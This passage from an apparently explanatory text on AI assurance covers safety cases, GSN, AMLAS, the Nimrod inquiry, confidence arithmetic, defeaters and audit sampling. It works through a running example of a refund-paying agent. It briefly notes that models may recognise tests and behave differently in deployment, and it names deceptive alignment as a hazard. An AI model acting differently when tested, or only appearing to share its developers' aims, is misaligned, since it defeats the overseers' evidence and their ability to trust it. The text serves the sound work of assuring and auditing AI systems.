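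In each industry, regulators moved from detailed technical rules to setting goals and leaving operators to show that they had met them. This approach suits AI because several of the main testing standards for it are still drafts. But somebody competent has to judge each argument on its merits, which takes much longer than checking a system against a list.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Gaps are hard to find in an argument that runs through hundreds of pages of prose, so many engineers draw the argument as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York created the best-known method, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in the early 1990s, building on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how people argue. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the notation's elements.

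| Element | What it contains | Example, adapted from the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim, written as a full sentence | System X can tolerate the failure of any single component |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a claim to its sub-claims | Argue that engineers have eliminated each hazard |
| Context | Information that fixes the claim's meaning or scope | The list of known hazards |
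| Assumption | A statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported | The list includes every credible hazard |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The fault analysis for one hazard |

Arrows run down from the main goal through sub-goals to the evidence. Loops are not allowed, so no claim can support itself. An author who has not yet argued for a goal marks it with a hollow diamond, so readers know the gap is deliberate.

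When an author draws arrows from a goal to two sub-goals in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), they are asserting that the sub-goals, if true, are sufficient to establish the goal. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true, but the diagram lets readers see exactly which step they doubt.

### AMLAS and the US defence framework

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, applies GSN to machine learning components such as a car's pedestrian detector. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. At the end of each stage, the developer fills in a ready-made argument pattern with that stage's evidence.

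| Stage | What the developer does | Can the refund shop do it with a rented model? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Gives the component its share of the system's safety requirements | Yes |
| Requirements | Turns them into something measurable | Yes |
| Data management | Specifies, collects and checks the data | For test data only |
| Model learning | Trains the model and logs the decisions made | No |
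| Verification | Tests the model on data its developers have not seen | Yes |
| Deployment | Installs it and monitors whether assumptions still hold | Yes |

For the pedestrian detector, the scoping stage might produce the requirement that the car recognise people near a crossing from 50 metres away. The next stage turns this into a rule about the model's output, for instance that the box it draws around a person must be no more than 10% too large in any direction. If the developers assumed daylight, the car has to monitor the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

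*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a full AMLAS case for an emergency braking system and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process calls for. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to models that learn by trial and error, using a delivery vehicle as the example.

AMLAS covers only the component and assumes the wider system's safety requirements are correct. It was also designed mainly for models trained once on labelled examples. The refund shop has no access to its supplier's training data or development log, so two of the six branches would be wholly or partly empty. A pattern can't guarantee that the evidence in it is good. Hawkins and colleagues list neuron coverage among their examples of verification evidence, although it is a poor guide to whether a model works.

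*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for US defence systems, starts from the whole system instead. It gives every system the same main claim, that within its defined scope the system will do what its users need without unacceptable risks for as long as it exists. The defined scope serves as a GSN context, though the framework doesn't prescribe a notation. In the first of three phases, developers split the main claim into sub-claims and decide what evidence they need and how reviewers will accept the case. In the second, they test and improve the system until its stakeholders accept the main claim. In the third, after release, they monitor the system and reassess it regularly and after major changes.

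Kapusta and colleagues want a single argument because separate offices can each approve a system and miss a danger that falls outside what each one checks. Security testers may look for ordinary software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and neither may ask whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously. In the refund shop, engineers could approve the payment tool and policy staff could approve the agent's answers without anyone testing the tricks customers might use. But like NIST's framework, their approach sets no limits on risk, so a lenient board could accept a weak case.

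### The refund agent's argument

A short case for the refund agent might look like this:

- **Main goal:** The agent can go live without unacceptable risk.
- **Context:** The board accepts an expected loss of up to $5,000 a month and no loss above $50,000 in any one month.
- **Strategy:** Argue separately about routine errors, large-scale abuse and the doubtful cases that the agent passes to clerks.
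- **Assumption:** The risk register includes every serious way the agent could fail.
- **Sub-goals and evidence:**
  - *Error rate:* The agent pays fewer than 1% of ineligible requests. Evidence: the test of 1,000 requests.
  - *Abuse:* The circuit breaker halts payments by the 150th suspicious one. Evidence: records of practice runs.
  - *Human review:* Clerks correct at least 90% of the agent's mistakes in the cases they review. Evidence: a sample of their reviews.

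The evidence does not establish that the error rate is below 1%. Six wrong payments in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate of 0.3% to 1.3%, and the 300 clean tests do not support the claim because they were run on an earlier version of the model.

The team could test the roughly 4,200 requests it would need for a good chance of settling the matter. It could also ask whether the board needs the 1% limit. At an error rate of 1.4%, the agent would wrongly pay 28 requests a month at an average of $150, a loss of $4,200. With the breaker in place, the shared trick adds an expected $600, and the total of $4,800 is within the board's loss limit. The existing test supports the weaker claim that the error rate is below 1.4%, because the whole interval lies below that figure.

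The change is defensible because the board set its $5,000 limit before anyone ran the test. The case should still record the original 1% target and the reason for dropping it, or readers won't know that the team changed the target after seeing the result. The new limit also leaves little room for error. If the monthly chance of a trick were 3% instead of 2%, the expected loss would be $5,100.

### Why three 95% claims can make an 85% case

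Suppose a larger test supports the original error-rate claim and the shop reaches 95% confidence in each of the three sub-goals. It would be tempting to report 95% confidence in the whole case. But the main goal needs all three to hold, and each has a 5% chance of being false. In the worst case these doubts never overlap, and the chance that at least one sub-goal is false is 5% + 5% + 5% = 15%. The shop is guaranteed only 85% confidence that all three hold. In general, if d₁ to dₖ are the doubts about k sub-goals:

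confidence that all hold ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)

The true figure depends on how the doubts are related.

| Relation between the three doubts | Confidence that all three hold |
|---|---|
| No two sub-goals are ever false together | 85% |
| The doubts are independent | 85.7% |
| All three sub-goals are true or false together | 95% |

(Strictly, the 95% describes the statistical method, not the claim. The same sum then limits the chance that at least one of the three methods has given a wrong answer.)

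Overlapping doubts raise the figure. If the error test and the sample of reviews both rely on labels from the same clerks, bad labels could undermine both at once, so the two are less likely to fail separately. But overlap weakens controls that back each other up, such as the breaker and the clerks, because a trick that gets past one is then more likely to get past the other.

To guarantee 95% confidence in all three sub-goals together, the shop would need about 98.3% in each. For the error rate, this raises the number of clean tests from 299 to 408. With 20 sub-goals at 95% each, the doubts add up to 100%, so no confidence in the main goal is guaranteed. The strategy may also be in doubt. If the shop has 95% confidence in each of the three sub-goals, but there is a 10% chance that they leave out something important, the guaranteed confidence in the main goal falls from 85% to 75%.

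That 10% is a guess, and false precision is a serious objection to such calculations. A 95% based on someone's opinion of the clerks looks the same as a 95% based on a random sample. If a sceptical reviewer puts the clerks at 80%, the guarantee for the three sub-goals drops from 85% to 70%. The sum is useful for showing how quickly small doubts add up, but a board would learn more from seeing the basis for each figure than from a single total. Researchers have been trying to quantify confidence in safety cases since the 1990s, notably with Bayesian networks, which model how probabilities depend on one another. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins do not think that this or other recent research has brought a new theoretical understanding of the subject.

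### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which had missed the danger. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Haddon-Cave, found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people responsible therefore treated the safety case as paperwork.

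This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, reports that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the Nimrod safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The crews and engineers who used the aircraft had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been closed or properly controlled.

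The refund team could make the same mistake, since a few months without a mass trick could easily convince everybody that the agent is safe anyway. GSN may encourage this. Haddon-Cave warned that a GSN diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because its author starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and then looks for support. He had seen diagrams several yards long, whose complexity gave false comfort. He still considered safety cases invaluable when properly used, but he wanted them renamed "risk cases", kept short, and written in-house with a major role for the people who operate the equipment.

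### Do safety cases make systems safer?

There is little evidence on whether safety cases work. Sujan and colleagues found that industries had adopted them because explicit reasoning seemed plausibly better than unstated reasoning, not because anyone had shown that they work. A review of the British rules for major chemical hazards found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents. Aircraft are certified without safety cases and have an extremely low accident rate. However, a study of oil and gas companies in Australia and New Zealand reported that people there still considered safety cases the most effective approach, despite faults in how companies applied them.

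Habli and colleagues work at York, where GSN and AMLAS originated, and they also call the evidence for safety cases poor. They accept confirmation bias as a credible criticism. They point out that few safety activities have better evidence, since major accidents are rare and no company will pay to assure the same system twice for comparison. They think researchers should ask whether safety cases are better than the alternatives, and where and how they help.

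That comparison should include the time spent writing the argument. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it so. The usual alternative is a detailed standard that everyone must follow. Such standards work well for aircraft, but nobody has written one for an agent that pays refunds, so the reason to write an explicit argument is stronger there, even without proof that it prevents accidents.

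### Defeaters, reviewers and updates

The most direct remedy for confirmation bias is to make people argue against the case. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that a case's authors search for defeaters systematically and record both the doubts and the answers, much as safety engineers keep a log of hazards. They can also write a countercase, a complete argument that the main claim is false. The 2021 version of GSN added a dashed arrow for a challenge and a cross for whatever it defeats.

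The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group stresses that a challenge has to be attached to the part of the diagram it disputes. The refund agent's test of 1,000 requests may be sound evidence, but the step from six wrong payments to "fewer than 1%" fails, so the cross belongs on the arrow between the evidence and the claim.

Other defeaters lead to changes in the agent or its case:

| Defeater | Part it attacks | Possible answer |
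|---|---|---|
| An agent that refuses everybody would pass the error-rate test | The strategy, which covers only the shop's losses | Add a sub-goal on wrongful refusals |
| The agent may have recognised the test requests as tests | The step from the test to the error rate | Run it on live requests with payments disconnected |
| Customers may reword a trick so that the payments don't look suspicious | The abuse sub-goal | Also limit the total number of refunds per day |

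The shop owes about 600 refunds a day, so a daily limit of 750 would allow roughly 150 extra payments. At $200 each, these would cost $30,000, and a second day would take the loss above $50,000. Staff would therefore have to find the cause on the first day.

A team can list only the doubts it thinks of, and it may record weak ones that are easy to answer. Independent reviewers can add doubts that the case's authors would rather not raise. One engineer interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) thought that a big open discussion between several reviewers and the authors was the best way to gain confidence, although other participants described problems with reviews. *Defeater Cards* (2026) is one sign that researchers are still working out how to describe and manage defeaters.

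Reviewers need time and a readable case. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes how reviewers of very long cases first have to find the argument and may end up commenting mainly on its presentation. The paper proposes using a language model to review GSN cases, though an organisation that did so would also have to find out what the model misses. Sujan and colleagues add that many regulators have too few qualified staff and no clear criteria for accepting a case. After the Nimrod inquiry, the UK created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying independently. Defence Equipment & Support, the military's procurement organisation, counts this change among the inquiry's most significant results.

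A case also has to change with the system. The Nimrod inquiry found safety cases that sat on shelves and described ageing aircraft as originally designed. An AI agent can change overnight, and a diagram of the case helps the shop see which evidence it has to replace. If the shop switches to a new language model, the existing evidence no longer supports the error-rate claim, but the switch doesn't affect the $200 limit in the payment tool, which is ordinary code outside the model.

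### Safety cases for frontier AI

Interest in safety cases for frontier AI has grown quickly since 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. AISI researches them and has published templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. Two international reports from 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* and the *Singapore Consensus*, also discuss them.

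Some AI safety researchers object to safety cases. Greenblatt argues that they harm how developers think and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that developers could stop testing once they have a single convincing case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout a system's life, and that no safety engineer would stop evaluating a system once it is released. This answers the objection for good safety cases, but Nimrod shows how easily an organisation with a bad one can stop looking for risks.

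Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. Most published examples concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. Their argument for safety is that tests found no dangerous behaviour, and they include little about earlier choices, such as what went into the training data. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in a test. In one template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

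The criticism is stronger now that models can often recognise tests, because a case based only on tests before release could fail if the model behaved differently in those tests than in use. Evidence from development would support the case independently. But that support may be weak, since AI developers know far less about how training produces a given behaviour than aircraft engineers know about how a wing carries a load.

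As an alternative, Feakins and colleagues sketch a GSN case whose main goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophe. It covers two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each, it uses evidence from development, release and later monitoring. The sketch is only an illustration. A real case would have to show that the list of hazards was complete enough, which nobody yet knows how to do.

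It would also have to establish how much risk is acceptable. British safety law requires operators to reduce risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and Feakins and colleagues suggest the same test for frontier AI. They acknowledge that if the possible harm is the end of humanity, its severity looks infinite. Any remaining chance of it would then outweigh any cost, so a developer could never show it had done enough unless somebody first put a finite value on the loss.

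## Auditing: how evidence is gathered, sampled and judged

The refund shop's assurance case refers to test results and records that its own team produced. The board can follow the argument without knowing whether the records are accurate or whether the team left out unfavourable ones. Investors had the same problem once professional managers began to run large companies. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates modern auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. At first, auditors compared past transactions with a set of rules. From the 1980s they also examined an organisation's risks and the processes meant to control them.

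Suppose the board now allows a three-month trial in which the agent decides clear cases itself and passes doubtful ones to clerks. At the end, the team states that the shop paid fewer than 1% of ineligible requests, and the board hires an auditor to check the statement.

### Accepting the engagement

The auditor first decides whether to take the job. The IAASB's standard ISAE 3000 allows the auditor to accept only if the criteria are suitable and available to the report's users, the auditor expects to obtain the necessary evidence, and the work has a rational purpose. If the shop refuses to show its payment records and the auditor expects to be unable to reach any conclusion as a result, the auditor normally has to decline.

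The auditor and the shop then agree in writing that the engagement will cover the team's statement about payments during the trial. ICAEW lists several things that an engagement on a learned system could cover, including how developers designed it, the controls around it, its training data and the decisions it makes. A board told only that "the auditor has checked the agent" might assume that the engagement covered all of them.

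They also agree on the level of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and does less work, perhaps interviewing the team and comparing monthly figures without checking many individual refunds. The criteria must be equally good in both cases. An auditor who can't find enough evidence for reasonable assurance must not switch to limited assurance for that reason, since the missing evidence might have shown that the statement was false.

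### Materiality

Auditors do not check a statement to the last dollar. The IAASB counts an error or omission as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's users. Whether an error is material to the shop's board depends on how close the reported figure is to the board's limit of $5,000 a month in expected losses. An error of $500 would not change the board's decision if the team reports an expected loss of $2,400, but it could hide a breach of the limit if the team reports $4,800.

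Small errors can also be material when added together, so auditors often plan their work around a stricter figure than the one that matters to users. The refund auditor might test whether the rate of wrong payments is below 0.8% to leave room for mistakes that the tests miss.

Harms that don't appear in the accounts are harder to judge. Suppose the team correctly reports that the agent refused 360 eligible customers a month but omits that 300 of them wrote in French. The omission does not affect the shop's reported losses. Financial auditors often start from a rule of thumb, such as 5% of a company's pre-tax profit, but no such rule exists for unequal treatment of customers. The IAASB tells auditors to consider the number of people affected, any breach of the law and whether somebody acted deliberately, but leaves them to decide how much each factor matters, so two competent auditors could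 disagree about how serious the 300 refusals are.

The definition also depends on who will use the report. If the board is the only user and does not care about French-speaking customers, an auditor could argue that the omission is immaterial. The shop can prevent this by adding a limit on wrongful refusals in each language to the criteria. The auditor may then give separate conclusions on payments and refusals, so that a good result on one does not hide a bad result on the other.

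### Planning with the audit risk model

Auditors plan how much evidence to collect by estimating three risks. Inherent risk is the chance that the statement would be materially wrong if the shop had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls fail to prevent or correct the error. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it. Financial auditors are taught to multiply them:

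accepted audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% risk overall, puts inherent risk at 80% because the agent is new, and puts control risk at 50% because clerks review the doubtful cases. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%.

This figure determines the sample size. The table shows how many ineligible requests the auditor would have to check, without finding a wrong payment, to rule out a rate of 1%.

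| Control risk | Allowed detection risk | Clean requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31.25% | 116 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 207 |
| 100% (no reliance on controls) | 6.25% | 276 |

Good controls reduce the testing needed, but nobody has measured the 80% or the 50%. IAASB says that assessing these risks is a matter of judgement rather than precise measurement, and it lists the three components without giving the formula. An auditor of invoices can at least look at earlier audits of the same company, but the refund agent has no such history. An auditor who guessed 40% for inherent risk instead of 80% would need only 138 clean requests instead of 207. An auditor with no basis for either estimate can set both at 100%, and would then need 299 clean requests, the same number as when testing is the only evidence.

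The 5% is also easily mistaken for the chance that a favourable report is wrong. Suppose there are 100 engagements with these risks. In 40 of them, the statement is false and the controls have not corrected it, and the auditor misses the error in five of the 40. Even if the auditor approves all 60 true statements, five of the 65 favourable reports are wrong, or 1 in 13. A board that receives a favourable report should therefore put the chance that it is wrong above 5%.

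### Tests of controls and tests of details

In a test of details, the auditor examines results directly, for example by comparing a refund with the order and the policy. In a test of controls, the auditor checks whether a safeguard worked, for example whether a clerk opened the order record before approving a refund. For reasonable assurance, the IAASB requires tests of controls when the auditor's risk estimate assumes that the controls work, or when other tests alone could not provide enough evidence.

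A sample has to come from a population in which the error could appear. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator PCAOB, gives the example that asking customers to confirm the debts in a company's books will not reveal debts the company never recorded. Similarly, a sample of clerks' reviews will not reveal a trick that makes the agent confident enough to pay without asking a clerk. To find payments made this way, the auditor has to sample from everything the agent paid.

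A control can also fail without producing a wrong result, since a clerk who approves a refund without opening the record may still be right. The PCAOB therefore expects errors to be less common than lapses in a control. If clerks skip the record in 4.9% of reviews and the agent's suggested decision is independently wrong in 10% of all reviews, both happen in only about 0.5% of reviews.

### Sixty reviews without a lapse

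Attribute sampling estimates how often items have a yes-or-no property. Here the auditor defines a lapse as a review in which the clerk decided without opening the order record, then draws 60 reviews at random from the trial. The computer logs show no lapse in any of them. Solving (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 5%, the same calculation used for the agent's 300 clean tests, gives 95% confidence that the lapse rate p is below about 4.9%.

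Most auditors look up the limit in a table instead of calculating it. These figures come from McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces the US accountants' institute's sampling guide:

| Lapses found in 60 reviews | Upper limit on the lapse rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 10.2% |
| 3 | 12.5% |

Before sampling, the auditor sets a tolerable rate, the highest lapse rate at which they could still rely on the control as planned. The PCAOB suggests that 5% or less may be reasonable if the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more if there is other evidence. With a tolerable rate of 5%, one lapse in 60 reviews is too many. The AUASB, the Australian standard-setter, has auditors treat an item as a lapse if they can't test it as planned or in a suitable alternative way, so one deleted log would raise the limit to 7.7%.

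Like the agent's own tests, this one can fail a good performer. If clerks lapse in only 1% of reviews, there is a 45% chance of at least one lapse in 60. The PCAOB considers failing a good control less serious than trusting a bad one, because the auditor will normally respond by doing more work. A larger sample would help, since one lapse in 93 reviews also keeps the limit at 5%. The auditor has to plan the larger sample in advance, because adding reviews only after finding a lapse would give the control a second chance to pass.

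The result shows that clerks open the record, but the shop's assurance case rests on the stronger claim that they correct at least 90% of the agent's mistakes in the cases they review. If the agent made a mistake in 10% of the 60 reviewed cases, the sample contains only six. Even if clerks corrected all six, the auditor could be 95% confident only that they correct more than about 61% of mistakes. To show 90% with the same confidence, the auditor would need 29 mistakes, all corrected, which would mean checking about 290 reviews. A quicker method is to plant 29 known mistakes among the clerks' ordinary cases and see whether they correct them all.

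### From evidence to a written conclusion

The auditor must now weigh all the evidence, including any that contradicts the team's statement. IAASB also requires the auditor to ask the team to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. For the refund agent, this should include any abandoned test runs. A written confirmation is weak evidence by itself, but it makes it harder for the team to claim later that it was never asked for the information.

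With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the team's statement about refund payments is fairly stated in all material respects." With limited assurance, the auditor writes that, on the evidence obtained, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the statement is materially wrong.

A hurried reader could take the second wording as a guarantee, although an auditor who had checked very little could truthfully write it. To guard against this, IAASB requires a limited assurance report to describe the work done and state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. An auditor who finds something suspicious, such as a week in which refunds doubled, must also investigate until it is clear whether the statement is materially wrong or unlikely to be. But IAASB still accepts a wide range of work as limited assurance,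 from just enough for the report to add something of consequence to just below reasonable assurance. Two limited assurance reports on refund agents could therefore reflect very different amounts of checking.

The auditor does not have to choose between full approval and rejection:

| Conclusion | Example from the trial |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | The evidence supports the team's statement |
| Qualified ("except for") | The logs for one small group of requests are missing |
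| Adverse | The shop paid 3% of ineligible requests |
| Disclaimer | The shop lost most of its payment records, so the auditor gives no conclusion |

### What a SOC 2 report covers

The shop rents its language model from a supplier that will not let every customer's auditor inspect its systems. Cloud companies handle this problem by commissioning one report for all their customers. In the US scheme, SOC 2, an auditor examines a company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. KPMG's *SOC2* (2025) explains that the company's management chooses which of the five to include, and that customers remain responsible for the risks of work they outsource.

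A Type I report covers the design of the controls at a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, and it lists the auditor's tests and their results. Suppose the supplier requires two engineers to approve any change to the model. For a Type I report, the auditor would check that this rule exists and would prevent unapproved changes if people followed it. For a Type II report covering January to June, the auditor would also sample the changes made in those months and look for both approvals. KPMG suggests that a company consider a Type I report for its first examination.

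A good SOC 2 report would show that the shop's supplier protects customers' data and controls changes to the model, but not that the model applies the refund policy correctly. The processing integrity category covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately, but a supplier may leave it out. Even if it is included, an auditor might find that the supplier delivered every answer promptly and unaltered, although some of the answers were wrong. The supplier's controls may also depend on the customer's own precautions, so the report's conclusion on security offers the shop little protection if it shares its access key carelessly.

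### Can an auditor rely on controls over a learned system?

ICAEW says that tests of details alone may not show whether a system created through machine learning works correctly. In such cases, it advises auditors to focus on tests of controls, as they would wherever the volume or complexity of the work made individual checks impractical. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* also recommends examining the controls, along with testing the system directly. These direct tests include adversarial tests, in which the auditor gives the system inputs designed to make it fail, and tests of whether its outputs are consistent across different scenarios.

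ICAEW's advice works well for payment software that won't release money without two approvals. An auditor who finds that the rule worked all year has learned something about every payment, including those outside the sample. Controls over how developers build a model are much less closely connected to what the model does. In ICAEW's example of a model that assesses credit applications, the auditor tests a control by reviewing how the lender removed gender, and clues to it such as first names, from the training data. To test details, the auditor resubmits applications with only the gender reversed and checks whether the decision changes.

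A biased model could pass both tests. If it never receives the applicant's gender, reversing the gender cannot change its decision. It could still have learned to mark down applicants with career breaks or certain shopping habits, which are more common among women. The auditor would have a better chance of noticing this by comparing approval rates for men and women. If the lender approves 60% of men and 42% of women, the ratio is 0.7. This does not prove discrimination, because the two groups may differ in income, but it gives the auditor a reason to investigate, which neither of the other tests would.

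Financial auditing rules don't allow auditors to rely on controls alone either. ISA 330, the IAASB's standard on how financial auditors should respond to risk, requires some direct testing of every material class of transactions, however good the controls seem. Managers can override a control, and staff can follow a procedure without thinking.

Direct testing gives the auditor no equivalent of the 4.9% limit to report, because the red team's 40 hours of failed attacks were not a random sample of what customers will try. The auditor could instead issue what accountants call an agreed-upon procedures report, which describes the attacks and their results without drawing a conclusion. A board could still find this useful if it knew how skilled the attackers were.

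A direct test also applies only to the version of the agent that the auditor tested, but controls can supply evidence about the months between tests. If the auditor tests the agent in June and finds that nobody can change its model or instructions without rerunning the tests, the June result is still some evidence about the agent in September. The direct tests, in turn, show whether the system that the controls protect works. ICAEW is right that tests of details are not enough by themselves, but the combination in Compact is the better plan.

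### Agreeing on criteria and a period

Financial auditors compare accounts with detailed rules that other auditors also use. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes a joint report in which the accountants' institutes of the US and Canada named the shortage of suitable criteria for AI as a prominent obstacle. For example, "the agent is fair" can mean that refund rates are equal across languages or that error rates are, and an agent might meet one criterion and fail the other.

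Compact recommends that auditors adapt their criteria to each system and its stakeholders, so that they can demand better explanations for loan decisions than for film recommendations. But IAASB requires criteria to give reasonably consistent results when different auditors use them, and criteria that each auditor adjusts are unlikely to do so. Compact acknowledges the risk of inconsistency and recommends recognised frameworks such as NIST's, but NIST leaves the acceptable level of risk to each organisation. Where no agreed criteria exist for the whole system, an auditor can restrict the engagement to a part that has them. For the refund agent, this might mean giving a conclusion on wrong payments and none on fairness. Readers then have to understand that the auditor did not examine fairness.

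The report must also apply to a stated date or period. The two institutes suggest that a report on controls might cover six months or a year, and the responsible party chooses the period. Suppose the shop commissions a six-month report and its supplier updates the model every four months, so the report will always cover at least two versions of the agent. If the update comes after four months and the auditor spreads 60 reviews evenly over the period, only 20 will cover the new version. Clerks may have become less careful because the new version writes more convincing summaries. From those 20 reviews alone, the auditor could conclude only that the lapse rate is below 14%, according to the sampling table in McGraw Hill.

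Issuing the report adds a further delay. According to KPMG, the usual target for a SOC 2 report is 30 to 45 days after the period ends. IAASB does not require the auditor to make further checks after the date of the report. ICAEW therefore proposes a programme of occasional reviews for systems that keep learning. The auditor could also draw a separate sample for each version of the model, though this would roughly double the work each time it changed.

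### Early audit methods for AI

Raji and colleagues published one of the first complete methods in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). Most earlier audits of AI had come from outsiders who examined products already in use. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed theirs for a company's internal auditors to use before release. It has five stages:

1. **Scoping:** the auditors set out the system's purpose, the company's stated principles and the harms that might follow.
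2. **Mapping:** they find out who is building the system, who will be affected and how the parts fit together.
3. **Collecting artifacts:** they gather documents about the data, the model and the decisions made during development, and note what is missing.
4. **Testing:** they test the system, including with adversarial inputs, and rank the risks.
5. **Reflection:** they compare the results with the company's principles and recommend changes or, if necessary, abandoning the product.

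The method borrows failure mode and effects analysis from safety engineering and the design history file from medical device development. Internal auditors can see far more than outsiders, including tests a team has abandoned. However, the criteria are largely the company's own principles, so two companies could complete the same five stages and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) adapts financial auditing to audits of algorithms by outside auditors. In its "criterion audit", the auditor first learns about the system and its context. The company then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor checks that they are genuine, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor publishes a report on which criteria the company has met, and the system receives a certificate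 showing the result.

Lam and colleagues tried the method on a New York City law that requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools. The audit must at least calculate how often a tool favours candidates of each sex and ethnic group. They wrote eight criteria for that calculation and added three on governance and three on risk assessment, because they doubted that anyone could trust the numbers without knowing how the company had produced them. An auditor might discover, for example, that a tool lists candidates over several pages and that recruiters rarely look beyond the first. The company would then need to count who appears on the first page, as well as who passes the tool's minimum score.

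In the framework by Lam and colleagues, auditors normally verify tests that the audited company has carried out, instead of running their own. Lam and colleagues argue that this is quicker for companies with many systems and that auditors are better placed to judge tests they did not perform. They accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. The framework comes from practical experience, but they all work for a company that sells these audits, and they do not compare the results with those of another method.

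The New York law also requires little. An employer complies if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary, even if the results are poor. The EU's rules for audits of large online platforms at least require the auditor to rate the outcome as positive, positive with comments, or negative.

Since then, the accounting profession has produced more guidance than completed audits. A report from the accountancy firm EY and the accountants' association ACCA, covered by CFOtech Australia, divides AI assessments into checks of governance, conformity with rules, and performance. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* describes many firms as still exploring AI assurance as a service. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a set of AI Assurance Levels for frontier AI.

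### Power's criticism of audit as ritual

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power made the best-known case against the spread of auditing. He called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort. In his account, auditors increasingly examine an organisation's systems of control instead of its actual work. Organisations respond by creating records that are easy to audit, which can take time away from the work. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually demand more auditing, although nobody has established how much the first audit achieved.

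The criticism applies closely to some AI audits. A shop whose AI agent handles refunds could write an AI policy, appoint a committee, keep neat minutes and receive a favourable report on all three, even though the agent gave refunds to anyone who claimed to know the manager. Mökander reports that safety audits can similarly turn into box-ticking and make accidents more likely by creating a false sense of security.

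Mökander nevertheless finds something useful in Power's description, because a regular and open procedure can help people with competing interests trust one another, even though nobody can remove every risk from an AI system. The shop, its customers and its insurer might all accept a result from a procedure they had agreed on beforehand. This is a good reason to have a shared procedure, but it doesn't answer Power's main objection, because people can also take comfort from a procedure that misses serious faults.

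Power also argued that auditing leads to a "regress of mistrust", in which people who distrust a company send in an auditor, but then need a reason to trust the auditor, and so on. To address this, Lam and colleagues want auditors to publish their criteria and results so that outsiders can judge the audit itself. Publication would let a researcher notice that an auditor had tested the refund agent only in English. It would not help much if the auditor had accepted false records, since the published report would look the same as one based on accurate records.

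A stronger reply is that some audit procedures can reveal failures. If clerks skipped the order record in 10% of reviews, the chance of finding no lapse in 60 randomly chosen reviews would be only about 0.2%, so a clean result is evidence about what the clerks did. Checking that the shop has a written review policy provides almost no such evidence, because a shop with careless clerks could have the same policy. Power's criticism applies most strongly to audits whose checks nearly every organisation would pass. A board can look for this weakness by asking the auditor which results would have led to an adverse conclusion.

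## Auditor independence and access: who pays and who can see

In the refund example, the shop chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. An auditor who wants to keep the client can favour it without writing anything false. For instance, the auditor could check fewer requests by choosing a low figure for inherent risk, and nobody could prove the figure wrong. The shop also controls the records, so it can influence what the auditor sees.

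### What financial auditing changed after Enron

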